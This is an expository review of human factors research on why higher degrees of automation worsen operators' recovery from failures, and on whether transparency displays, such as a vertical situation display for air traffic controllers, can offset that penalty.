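# Transparency and operator engagement as remedies for poor recovery from automation failures

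## How automation makes rare failures harder to handle

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people would otherwise do, but it rarely does all of that work. A pilot supervises an autopilot, an air traffic controller uses software that checks for aircraft on collision courses, and a physician reads a diagnosis that a program has suggested. Researchers call the people in these jobs operators. Operators usually perform better and find the work easier with automation than without it.

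An operator who has watched a machine do a task correctly for hours may be slow to notice when it fails, or may misread the cause. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have run experiments on this problem since the late 1970s. Many have found that performance drops more when the automation has taken over a larger share of the work. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares the effect to felling a tree, where a higher tree falls harder. The failure-recovery penalty is the extra loss in performance, when automation fails, that comes with a higher degree of automation.

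Researchers have proposed helping operators recover from automation failures by showing them what the automation is doing and why, or by keeping them involved, for instance by requiring their consent before it acts. The more hopeful researchers think a good display could keep automation from worsening recovery at all, without giving up any of its benefits. Judging these proposals requires knowing in what ways automation worsens recovery and what counts as catching a failure.

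### Degree of automation and the operator's state of mind

Degree of automation (DOA) is how much of a person's mental and physical work the automation takes over. It depends partly on which stage of the work is automated. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out, and help with later stages counts as more automation than help with earlier ones. It also depends on how much the automation does within a stage. Wickens gives the example of a cockpit collision-avoidance aid. The simplest version displays all nearby aircraft. A more automated version displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat, so the pilot has less to sort through. The next offers a choice of manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left, and the most automated issues a single command to climb and sometimes executes the manoeuvre itself.

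The scale ranks levels of automation but does not measure the differences between them. For example, it ranks a command to climb above a traffic display, but nobody can say how much more automation the command involves.

Workload, the mental demand of a task, normally falls as the degree of automation rises, because the machine does more of the mental work. Researchers measure workload by asking people to rate it, by testing how well they perform a second task at the same time, or by recording bodily signals such as heart rate.

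Situation awareness tends to suffer. The term means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People remember what they have done themselves better than what they have merely watched, a regularity that psychologists call the generation effect, so an operator who no longer chooses the actions is likely to have a poorer picture of the system's state. Operators also look less. Complacency is the usual word for failing to monitor automation that has so far been reliable. It sounds like a reproach, though the behaviour is often a sensible use of limited attention. In a model that Wickens uses to predict where operators look, four quantities determine the chance of a glance at any part of the workspace:

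chance of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much the display stands out, effort is how much work it takes to look there, expectancy is how likely the operator thinks it is that something will happen there, and value is how much the information matters to the task. When an autopilot has never erred, expectancy is very low. As automation improves, operators therefore supervise it less and become less able to step in when it matters. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a literature review, calls this difficulty the "automation conundrum".

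### The trade-off in experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by how well people performed, with ties where the difference was not statistically significant. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the rankings match perfectly, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated.

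As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, with an average tau of 0.51 across 16 experiments, but performance after a breakdown, when people had to take over by hand, got worse (−0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness also fell (−0.29), although only five of the 11 experiments that measured it found a loss and two found a gain. Results for self-rated workload were the least consistent. It fell in six of 12 experiments, stayed level in four and rose in two, for an average of −0.24.

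The losses grew unevenly as the degree of automation increased. Six of the experiments included both conditions where automation only analysed information and conditions where it also selected an action. Among those six, tau was −0.90 for performance after a breakdown and 0.68 for routine performance. People who still choose the action themselves seem to keep much of their ability to cope, even when a machine has sorted the information for them. However, Onnasch and colleagues made this comparison after the main analysis and with only six experiments, so the −0.90 deserves less confidence than its size suggests. A tau near −1 also shows only that the losses lined up almost perfectly with the degree of automation, not how large they were.

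*Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* (Li, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the loss with an experiment on a simulated robotic arm. The 36 participants moved the arm to a target past hazards that included a table, working out the arm's position from three camera views. The task is hard, and astronauts train extensively for the real version. In the manual condition, participants steered using a set of coordinates. In another condition they still steered, but an orange line showed the recommended path and how far they had strayed from it. In the most automated condition, an autopilot followed the line while they watched.

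Participants practised for several hours with perfect automation, then did six experimental runs in which everything worked. On the seventh run, the coordinates were wrong and the orange line led into the table. The warning for nearby hazards also failed.

Up to that point, each step up in automation had improved performance and lowered workload. On the seventh run, people who steered with the help of the line did nearly as well as people who had no automation. People who supervised the autopilot did much worse on the two errors the experimenters counted, hitting the table and entering a no-fly zone. Both groups saw the same wrong line, but the first group moved the arm themselves, while the autopilot moved it for the second. This result fits the boundary in the pooled data and led Li and colleagues to recommend a medium stage of automation. The test was harsh, however, because the safeguard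 and the guidance failed together.

Students made up the samples in all but four of the 18 pooled experiments, so it is unclear whether professionals show the same penalty. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. They found that a higher degree of automation brought no penalty on failure and no reduction in workload, while situation awareness improved. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They objected that the failure was in a plant valve rather than in the automation, that eight crews were too few to establish the absence of an effect, and that the study did not measure routine performance. They regard the question as open.

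### Noticing, diagnosing and recovering

"Failure" covers several kinds of event in this literature. In the pooled data, performance after a failure meant performance after the automation had stopped completely and the person had taken over. The analysis counted cases in which people followed wrong advice without realising it as signs of poor situation awareness. In the robot-arm experiment, the automation kept running but did the wrong thing. These events pose different problems for an operator, because a system that has stopped is much easier to spot than one that is still moving but heading for the table.

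Handling a failure also takes several abilities, any of which can fail independently. The operator first has to notice that something is wrong. Wickens cites the China Airlines jet that went into a barrel roll after its crew had failed to monitor engine thrust. The operator then has to diagnose the problem by working out what the automation is doing and what state the system is now in. Finally, the operator has to recover, which often takes a manual skill that fades without practice. Wickens compares this to having forgotten long division when the calculator stops working.

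An operator might see the robotic arm nearing the table but not know whether the problem is the coordinates, the autopilot or their own reading of three camera angles. Another operator might know exactly what was wrong but handle the controls badly. A display that explains the automation's choices could plausibly help with diagnosis, but it is much less clear how it would restore a lost skill or help someone who is looking at another screen.

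When automation fails, how quickly the operator responds matters as well as whether the response succeeds. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task in which they had to keep aircraft from coming too close to one another. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the other half, it highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether the pair would conflict and intervene if so. Both versions missed the same six conflicts out of 30.

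The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they resolved, but the group with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. Counting only successes would not have revealed this delay, which can matter a good deal in busy airspace.

In the same experiment, participants rated their workload on a ten-point scale every three minutes. For each point their rating rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. This is a correlation, and difficult traffic might have increased both the ratings and the misses. Still, it suggests that a remedy that gives operators more to read or approve could lead them to miss some of the failures it was meant to help them catch.

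### First failures and recurring errors

The automation error on the seventh run with the robotic arm was a first failure, the first one an operator meets after a period of correct operation. According to Wickens, operators respond particularly poorly to first failures because these failures are totally unexpected.

Many experiments study frequent failures instead of rare ones. The automation assists on a series of trials and is wrong on a fixed share of them, often one in four or five. The six missed conflicts in 30 fit this pattern. After two or three errors, a participant knows that more may come. In the looking model, this raises expectancy and gives the participant a reason to check.

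Results from studies of recurring automation errors may not apply to first failures. A display might help people tell good advice from bad when they are already watching for errors, but not help someone who has stopped checking. Where automation almost never errs, as in much of aviation, a first failure is both a more realistic test than recurring errors and more dangerous.

First failures also take more participants to study than recurring errors, because each person can have only one, and it yields a single result, caught or missed. Suppose that 12 of 24 people catch the failure with an old display, and 18 of 24 people in a second group catch it with a new one. That increase from 50 to 75 percent would be a large practical gain, but with groups of that size it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. Recurring errors supply many observations per person, which helps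 explain why experimenters rely on them so heavily.

### Telling good advice from bad

When errors recur, researchers can score people's responses using signal detection theory, a statistical framework for measuring how well people tell signals from noise. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects, so in an advice task it measures the share of failures people catch. Accepting wrong advice is called misuse, and rejecting correct advice is called disuse.

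Neither rate means much alone. An operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and catches no failures. One who rejects everything catches every failure and might as well switch the automation off. Sensitivity, written d′ (pronounced "d prime"), combines the two rates to express how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong advice:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(rate of accepting wrong advice)

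The rate of accepting wrong advice is 1 minus the correct rejection rate. The function z gives the point on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a given proportion of the area lies. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.282 and z(0.30) is −0.524. An operator who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero.

Response bias, written c, is the operator's general tendency to agree or disagree with advice:

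c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(rate of accepting wrong advice)]

The formulas assume that the operator forms a noisy impression of how sound each piece of advice is. On average, correct advice seems sounder than incorrect advice by d′ standard deviations. The operator accepts advice that seems sounder than a certain threshold, and c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the threshold is below the midpoint, so the operator tends to agree.

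An operator with a hit rate of 0.90 and a correct rejection rate of 0.70 accepts wrong advice at a rate of 0.30, so d′ is 1.282 + 0.524, or 1.81, and c is −½ × (1.282 − 0.524), or −0.38. If a new display raises the hit rate to 0.95 and leaves the correct rejection rate unchanged, d′ rises to 2.17, since z(0.95) is 1.645, and c moves to −0.56. Sensitivity improves only because the operator rejects good advice less often. That is useful, but the operator handles failures no better, because they still accept three in ten wrong recommendations.

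Conversely, a display that makes people warier might lower the hit rate to 0.80 and raise correct rejections to 0.83. d′ would hardly change, and operators would catch more failures only because they reject more advice, whether right or wrong. The table compares the three cases for 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 200 are wrong.

| Case | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Correct advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
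|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.81 | −0.38 | 80 | 60 |
| Fewer good recommendations rejected | 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.17 | −0.56 | 40 | 60 |
| Warier operator | 0.80 | 0.83 | 1.80 | 0.06 | 160 | 34 |

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading than d′ here, because the wary operator catches the most failures of the three but makes the right call only 806 times in 1,000, compared with 860 with the original display. Correct rejection rates are also imprecise when the automation makes few errors. If a participant receives only six pieces of wrong advice, catching one more raises their rate by 17 percentage points.

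The warier operator accepts wrong advice 26 fewer times than with the original display, but rejects good advice 80 more times. This is an improvement if accepting wrong advice does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, which is likely when the advice concerns two aircraft on converging paths and much less likely when it concerns the wording of an email.

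## The argument that better displays remove the penalty without cost

Wickens, an emeritus professor of aviation and psychology, believes designers can repair the poor response to automation failures and still keep what automation offers when it works. His argument has four premises:

1. A higher degree of automation lowers the operator's situation awareness.
2. The loss of awareness causes the poor response when the automation fails.
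3. A good display restores awareness.
4. The display leaves the benefits of automation intact while the automation works.

If all four hold, people who supervise a highly automated system with a good display should handle its failures about as well as people with less automation, and should still work faster and with less effort the rest of the time. Wickens calls this remedy transparency, meaning either an explanation, in words or graphics, of what the automation is doing and why, or a clear picture of the raw data it is processing.

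### Two causes and two remedies

Whether better displays can remove the penalty without cost depends largely on why operators lose track of what the automation is doing. Wickens attributes this to inactivity, which weakens memory through the generation effect, and to the fact that many systems don't show operators the automation's activity.

If inactivity causes the poor recovery, the remedy is to lower the degree of automation so that people make more of the decisions themselves. With the robotic arm, they would steer by the orange line instead of using the autopilot. This made the failure easier to handle but ordinary runs worse, and Wickens labels the remedy "no free lunch".

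If operators lose track of what is happening because they cannot see it, a better display should solve the problem. The automation still chooses and carries out actions, so its speed and accuracy stay the same. Wickens therefore calls transparency a possible "free lunch", often with a question mark.

This argument rests partly on a review of 15 transparency studies, which Wickens reports in another talk, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*. Twelve of the studies found that transparency reduced the penalty when automation failed, sometimes eliminating it, and none found that it made the penalty worse. These results are encouraging, but a count of studies doesn't show how large the effect is, and a reduced penalty falls short of the argument's claim that better displays remove it. In the same talk, Wickens also advises designers to resist very high degrees of automation in safety-critical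 systems, advice that would be hard to justify if a good display could be relied on to remove the penalty.

### The air traffic control experiments

Wickens tests the idea using experiments that Fitri Trapsilawati ran for a doctorate in Singapore. Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart while delivering them on time. Their radar screen shows the airspace from above and gives each aircraft's altitude only as digits in a small label, so controllers must work out in their heads whether a climbing aircraft will pass safely over or under another.

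The automation was a conflict-resolution aid that recommended a manoeuvre, such as a climb, when two aircraft were on course to come too close. The controller could accept or reject the recommendation. This is a fairly high degree of automation because the system selects an action as well as directing attention to particular aircraft. Control centres had not yet adopted such aids when Wickens described the work.

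The aid gave bad advice on one trial in six. Its manoeuvre would resolve the conflict between the first two aircraft but send one of them into the path of a third, so a controller who checked only the original pair would miss the error. An aid that errs this often can still be useful. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, concluded that an imperfect aid helps in both light and heavy traffic if its reliability stays above a threshold. Wickens puts that threshold at about 75 percent for automation that detects conflicts.

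The remedy was a vertical situation display, which shows the airspace from the side. *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness* (Trapsilawati and Chen, 2017) describes a version of it in a related experiment with 30 working controllers from Singapore's civil aviation authority and air force. When controllers clicked on an aircraft's call sign, the display drew a line showing the altitude the aircraft would reach at each point along its route. A second click hid the line. The simulator reproduced Singapore's arrival and departure routes with 60 aircraft, and people playing the pilots carried out the controllers' spoken instructions. The aid offered its manoeuvre two minutes before each conflict.

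For the main result, Wickens pooled two of Trapsilawati's experiments, with 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience. Half had the vertical display. The aid they worked with was right for several blocks of traffic and then failed. The researchers recorded whether each participant kept the aircraft apart on this first failure. They also measured awareness by asking questions about the traffic, such as the relative altitude of a particular flight.

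Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, report that the aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7 percent and cut workload by 46.4 percent compared with working manually. Controllers would give up part of these benefits under a lower degree of automation. When the aid first failed, performance dropped sharply without the vertical display but much less with it. Routine performance was also slightly better with the display.

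The size of the reduction is harder to determine. According to the 2021 paper's abstract, the awareness that the display supported "offset the performance decrements by 30%". This could mean that the display removed 30 percent of the loss, leaving most of the penalty, or that the success rate on the first failure was 30 percentage points higher with the display. In groups of 24, the second reading would mean that about seven more people kept the aircraft apart, a large gain but one that rests on a single event per person. Wickens concludes that transparency can "soften the fall", which fits either reading and is more modest than the claim that better displays remove the penalty with no drawback.

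The awareness scores come from the related experiment with 30 controllers, who answered 72 percent of the questions correctly with the vertical display and 59 percent without it. With ten people in each group, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control* that the aid and the display helped both novices and professionals.

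### Whether lost awareness explains the penalty

The link between automation and awareness is too uncertain to support the argument. Wickens acknowledges that the effect in the pooled studies was weak, although statistically significant. Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear control-room study found that awareness improved with more automation, but that result is disputed, partly because of disagreement about what awareness is. Their measure tested whether operators knew which of the plant's parameters were important at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues replied that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. They argue that a proper test must measure whether operators know the current values as the failure unfolds.

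Few experiments supply this evidence. In a study by Griffiths and colleagues, students were slower to resolve missed conflicts when they had more automation. The researchers did not measure awareness because stopping the task to ask questions would have taken too long and interrupted it too much. They note that measuring it would have been valuable because it is central to the theory. Their result shows a penalty in response time but does not establish its cause.

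As Wickens points out, even a strong correlation between automation and awareness would not show that lost awareness causes poor recovery. Operators who rely heavily on a machine may both look at the traffic less and accept the machine's advice with less thought. Their awareness would then be low and their recovery poor, but restoring their awareness might not improve their recovery much. Faded manual skills could also slow recovery in an operator who understands the situation well.

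Trapsilawati's experiments show more than a correlation, because the researchers changed the display and observed the effects. Both awareness and success on the first failure increased. But the display could have improved each separately. A controller who glanced at the side view just before approving a climb might have seen the third aircraft then, without having had a better picture of the traffic beforehand. The controller would have been using the display to check the decision, and prior awareness would have had little to do with the success.

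Wickens's results give some reason to doubt that awareness fully explains the vertical display's benefit. The display raised awareness more when the aid was fully reliable than when it was wrong on one trial in six. If awareness were the whole explanation, one might expect the larger gain where the failures occurred. This does not refute the argument, since a modest gain might be enough to catch a failure. More direct evidence would be a finding that, among controllers with the same display, those who knew more about the traffic before the failure were the ones who caught it.

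Whether the benefit comes from awareness or from checking may not matter much to a designer who only wants fewer collisions, but it affects which other displays will work. If awareness is the cause, anything that keeps operators better informed should help, but if checking is the cause, a display helps only when it shows the particular fact that exposes the error.

### What the vertical display restored

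The vertical display showed aircraft positions, which the aid also used, but it did not explain the aid's reasoning, so controllers had to judge the advice for themselves. Wickens counts this as transparency because people can use the raw data to check the automation's work. That definition is reasonable, but the experiments with this display provide little evidence about displays that explain why a machine chose one action over another.

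Raw data were unusually well suited to revealing this failure. The mistake was a climb towards another aircraft, which a side view shows almost at a glance. An aid that combined dozens of variables might have no comparable picture, and without one, someone checking it would have to repeat much of the analysis it was meant to save.

The standard radar screen also lacked a side view, so the new display provided a view that controllers had lacked even before the aid was introduced. Wickens reports that the display improved awareness in all conditions, and it would probably help a controller managing climbing traffic without automation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better equipment rather than from making automation easier to understand.

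Showing operators more information does not necessarily raise their awareness. Trapsilawati and Chen gave a third group of controllers a fuller display with four panels, covering speed, position, rate of climb and altitude. The last panel contained the same kind of vertical information as the simpler display. Yet this group answered only 57 percent of the questions correctly, about the same as controllers with no extra display. Trapsilawati and Chen suspect information overload. The groups were small, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that information that helps on a simple display may be missed on a fuller one.

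Studies of other systems support a similar conclusion. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* covers 17 studies of transparency. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement, others found no effect, and none found a loss. A display that explains the automation therefore seems unlikely to reduce operators' awareness, but designers cannot assume it will help.

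It is also unclear whether seeing information on a display can replace the memory that comes from doing the work. Wickens treats inactivity and poor visibility as two possible causes of the same loss of awareness, and both could operate at once. A controller who devises a manoeuvre has to consider the surrounding traffic and may remember it a few minutes later, whereas one who approves a manoeuvre can read the relevant altitudes off a screen and forget them straight away. If both causes matter, a better display would recover only part of the lost awareness, and recovering the rest would require more active work.

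We cannot settle this from the awareness scores. Wickens's example question is about relative altitude, which the vertical display plotted. Wickens identifies the method as SAGAT, in which experimenters normally freeze the task and blank the screens before asking questions, but Trapsilawati and Chen say only that controllers answered questions during the session. If the screens stayed visible, a correct answer shows that a controller could find the altitude quickly, which is useful, but not that the controller had kept it in mind.

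Operators also have to take in what they look at. For the robotic-arm experiment, Wickens's team used the model of where operators look to predict how often participants would enter the hazard zones after the guidance failed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the results, although there were only three conditions. But participants did worse than the model predicted. Wickens explains the gap this way: "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not." A display can show the evidence of a failure without making a complacent operator think about it.

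A further objection is that controllers had to click to open one version of the vertical display, and someone who has come to trust the aid completely has little reason to click. The gain on the first failure suggests that, after several blocks of perfect advice, enough participants still consulted the display to improve the result. The experiments were far too short to show whether they would still do so after months of such advice.

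### Whether the routine benefits survive

The evidence for the fourth premise is better. Controllers with the vertical display resolved slightly more conflicts while the aid was working and reported lower workload. In a different task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) found that people with a more transparent aid accepted more of its correct advice, told good advice from bad more accurately and decided faster. The experiment did not measure awareness, so it supports the claim about routine benefits but does not test the explanation for them.

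Larger reviews point the same way. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency had a large positive effect on the accuracy of people working with automation and a medium one on their speed. It also improved awareness and made people depend more on the automation. Greater dependence helps while the automation is right, and may explain part of the improvement in routine performance. When the automation is wrong, dependence could make the error harder to catch. The meta-analysis covered responses to failures as well as normal operation, so this is a tension within the theory rather than evidence that transparency usually backfires.

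Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments, on a simulated task of steering a ship clear of others, are also evidence against treating transparency as a single remedy. Participants who were told beforehand which factors the aid considered used its advice better than those in an earlier study. Showing the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation brought no benefit. A display that adds information without benefit still takes up screen space and attention, even if it does no measurable harm. Wickens recognises this risk and advises designers to keep such displays simple so that they do not add to workload or distract the eye.

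### The experiment that is still missing

Trapsilawati's experiments compared controllers with and without the vertical display, but every automated condition used the same high degree of automation. The experiments did not test failures of an aid that only pointed out conflicts. Researchers need to compare at least two degrees of automation to measure the failure-recovery penalty, and they need to test each degree with and without the display to find out whether the display removes it. Wickens says that this experiment "remains to be done".

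Suppose that without the display, 80 percent of people catch a first failure with the lower degree of automation and 60 percent with the higher, a penalty of 20 percentage points. A display that raised both figures by 15 points would be well worth having, but the penalty would still be 20 points. A display that raised only the second figure, to 80 percent, would remove the penalty. Researchers who tested only the higher degree of automation would find an improvement in both cases and could not tell whether the display had reduced the penalty.

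The practical obstacle is the number of people needed, since each can have only one first failure. At the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 140 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 560 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a 20-point penalty had disappeared. That is more than ten times as many as in the pooled air traffic control data. Measuring response time as well as success might reduce the number, but the experiment would still be difficult to arrange with professional controllers.

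No later experiment appears to have included all four groups. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It gave 192 people a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation failed once. The lower degree of automation highlighted conflicts and near-misses but left people to resolve the conflicts, while the higher degree resolved conflicts itself. Some participants had one kind of automation, and others had both and could use the highlighting to check the higher degree.

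When the highlighting worked and only the automatic resolution failed, people who had both noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with automatic resolution alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. This is close to what Wickens would predict, since the system remained highly automated and extra information about the traffic helped people catch its mistake.

But when both kinds of automation failed together, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with automatic resolution alone. People seem to have used the highlighting to decide where to look, and so missed a conflict that was not highlighted. Participants who had only the highlighting did worst when it failed, with a miss rate 42 points higher than that of people whose automatic resolution failed.

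That last result is also a problem for the other remedy, lowering the degree of automation, which is supposed to keep people involved enough to cope with a failure. The less automated group coped worse. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment did not do worse with highlighting, but the highlighting failed several times, so they could learn from the early misses that an unmarked pair might still be dangerous. Participants in Bowden and colleagues' experiment had no earlier failure to learn from.

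Highlighting differs somewhat from the kind of display Wickens has in mind, because software selects which aircraft to emphasise. The vertical display left that judgement to the controller, and in Trapsilawati's experiments it kept working when the aid failed. A display that used the same faulty data as the automation could confirm the error it was supposed to expose, much as the orange line led people's eyes towards the table in the robotic-arm experiment.

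## What transparency means and which parts of a system it can reveal

Wickens's definition of transparency includes raw data, such as the aircraft positions on Trapsilawati's vertical display. Most researchers use the word more narrowly, for information about the automation itself. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) defines transparency as the principle that operators should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects directly on their screens. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines it as how well a display helps an operator understand an intelligent agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In this literature, an agent is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence.

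In this narrower sense, transparency means displaying what the automation is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen next. Raw data is a separate category.

### Four kinds of information

Suppose the conflict-resolution aid recommends that aircraft A climb to avoid aircraft B, but the climb would take A into the path of aircraft C. Each kind of information gives the controller a different chance of catching the error.

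| Kind of information | What the controller might see | How it could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The altitudes and routes of all three aircraft | C is visibly in the way |
| State and purpose | The aid is resolving the conflict between A and B | C is not mentioned |
| Reasoning | A climb keeps A clear of B and costs less time than a turn | The aid compared A only with B |
| Projections | A's predicted path and its distance from other traffic | The path passes close to C, if the prediction includes C |

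Everything in the table except the raw data comes from the automation and can repeat its mistake. If the aid has no record of C, its prediction will show A climbing safely through empty airspace. Raw data can contradict the aid, but they leave the controller with the most work. An explanation narrows the search by showing what the aid took into account, and so what it may have left out. Raw data and explanations are therefore most useful together.

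Some researchers use the term "transparency" more broadly. According to Pharmer and colleagues, the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also counted confidence ratings and instruction in how the aid's algorithms work. Instruction describes the system in general, whereas the displays in the table concern the case at hand. A confidence rating also concerns the case at hand, but it doesn't explain the number, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats it as separate from transparency.

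### The three-level model

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, adapted the standard account of situation awareness into the model that has dominated this research, Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT). Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered. Level 3 covers what it predicts will happen, how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

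One of their examples is a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad and finds its own way to a rally point. At level 1, its display shows its location, destination and remaining resources. At level 2, it shows the priority behind the mule's choices, such as saving time or saving resources. At level 3, it shows when the mule is expected to arrive and what resources it will have left. If the mule leaves the direct route, level 1 shows the detour, level 2 might show that the mule is conserving power, and level 3 shows how late it will be.

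A soldier who needs the supplies at once can see the arrival time and reject the detour without knowing the reason for it. Chen and colleagues say that for urgent decisions in general, the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough. They regard the levels as different aspects of an agent, not as steps that a display must follow in order.

Experimenters have nevertheless tested the levels as cumulative steps. In all the studies in the review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, the more transparent displays kept the information from the less transparent ones and added to it. A gain from adding level 3 to a display that already has levels 1 and 2 therefore does not show whether level 2 was needed.

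*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment of this kind with the mule. Participants watched a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of the mule through its display. Each used four versions of the display: level 1 alone, levels 1 and 2, all three levels without uncertainty, and all three with it. Participants predicted the mule's future state better with all three levels than with fewer, and their workload did not rise. Marking the uncertainty of the information brought no further benefit.

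Participants also understood the reasons for the mule's actions better when the display showed all three levels than when it showed only levels 1 and 2, although both versions included those reasons. Seeing where a plan leads may help people understand why the agent chose it. If so, the levels are less separate for operators than they are in the model. The effect on awareness was modest, with the display version accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in scores.

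Participants trusted the mule most when they saw all three levels. Chen and colleagues, however, think a good display should raise an operator's trust only in a reliable agent and lower it in an unreliable one, so that the operator accepts correct proposals and overrides wrong ones.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call the SAT model the most ambitious account of transparency but think it is too early to treat it as validated. Designers have interpreted it inconsistently, sometimes putting the same information at different levels. Performance has not always improved as levels were added, and there are few results on awareness. They also want experiments to include a control condition with no transparency. Until researchers settle these problems, the model is more useful as a checklist of what a display could show than as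 a prediction of what will help.

Another model, by Lyons, covers both the information people need about a robot and, as the review describes it, the information the robot needs about the people it works with. One team used the model to design a display for a self-driving car that showed when autonomous mode was available, what the car had detected and why it had made a manoeuvre. The mule's display included some of the information in Lyons's model, because it showed what the mule had registered the soldiers as doing. If the squad has taken cover but the display shows it as advancing, a soldier can tell at once why the mule is about to do something unhelpful.

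### Seeing into the automation and seeing through it

Engineers who build remote-controlled robots often use "transparent" in nearly the opposite sense. They want a connection so fast and feedback so good that the operator seems to be handling the distant object directly and forgets the machine in between. The review calls this "seeing-through" transparency, and calls the kind that exposes the automation's workings "seeing-into" transparency. Skraaning and colleagues prefer to call the seeing-into kind "apparency", a term from the 1970s, to avoid confusing the two.

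Seeing-through design works well where nobody needs to intervene. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a loss of traction silently, and drivers would gain little from a display explaining each correction. But designers may wrongly assume that nobody will need to intervene, as Skraaning and colleagues argue happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing than those of earlier 737s, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessors. It left MCAS out of both the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model.

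In the fatal crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply, and MCAS forced the nose down. The pilots could tell that something was wrong, but nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause. Early in the design, Boeing had considered a light to warn pilots if MCAS failed.

Ecological interface design presents the limits and relationships that govern a task as shapes, sizes and colours that people can take in at a glance. In one design that Chen and colleagues describe, a grid of squares represents an uncrewed vehicle's full fuel capacity. Coloured blocks show how much fuel each planned task will use, and a red line marks the level at which the vehicle must refuel. If a new plan needs too much fuel, the operator can see its blocks cross the line without having to follow the planning software's calculations.

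Like seeing-through design, this directs attention to the task, but it does not require the automation to be invisible. Designers have also used ecological displays to show an agent's abilities, limitations and intentions. Chen and colleagues report that these displays consistently helped people understand what agents were doing and predict what they would do next.

The vertical display also showed the work, which was enough for controllers to spot and reject a bad recommendation. The 737 MAX pilots, however, had to counter something that was already happening and could have had several causes. Seeing the work may therefore be enough to judge a proposal, but an operator who has to take over from misbehaving automation also needs to know which system is acting.

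### Is transparency more than extra information?

Experiments on transparency normally add a display to a system that already gives advice. People do better with the display, but perhaps they would have done just as well with the same information and no advice. They might even do better without the advice, since someone who has to decide unaided has more reason to study the display.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students who chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 simulated missions. The better choice depended on how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these criteria varied between missions. A map showed these figures, along with factors such as traffic, which changed a vehicle's figures only if they lay on its route.

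Some students had only the map and the weights. Others also had bar charts of the scores the software calculated for each vehicle. The rest had charts that also showed how much each factor added to or subtracted from each score. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommendation from the software and 60 without one.

The software recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5 percent of missions because it had missed a factor or miscalculated its effect. The same kinds of error appeared in the charts when there was no recommendation. Sometimes the software made a smaller error that did not change which vehicle was better, so students could not simply reject its advice whenever they found a mistake. After each mission, students with charts also judged whether the charts were accurate.

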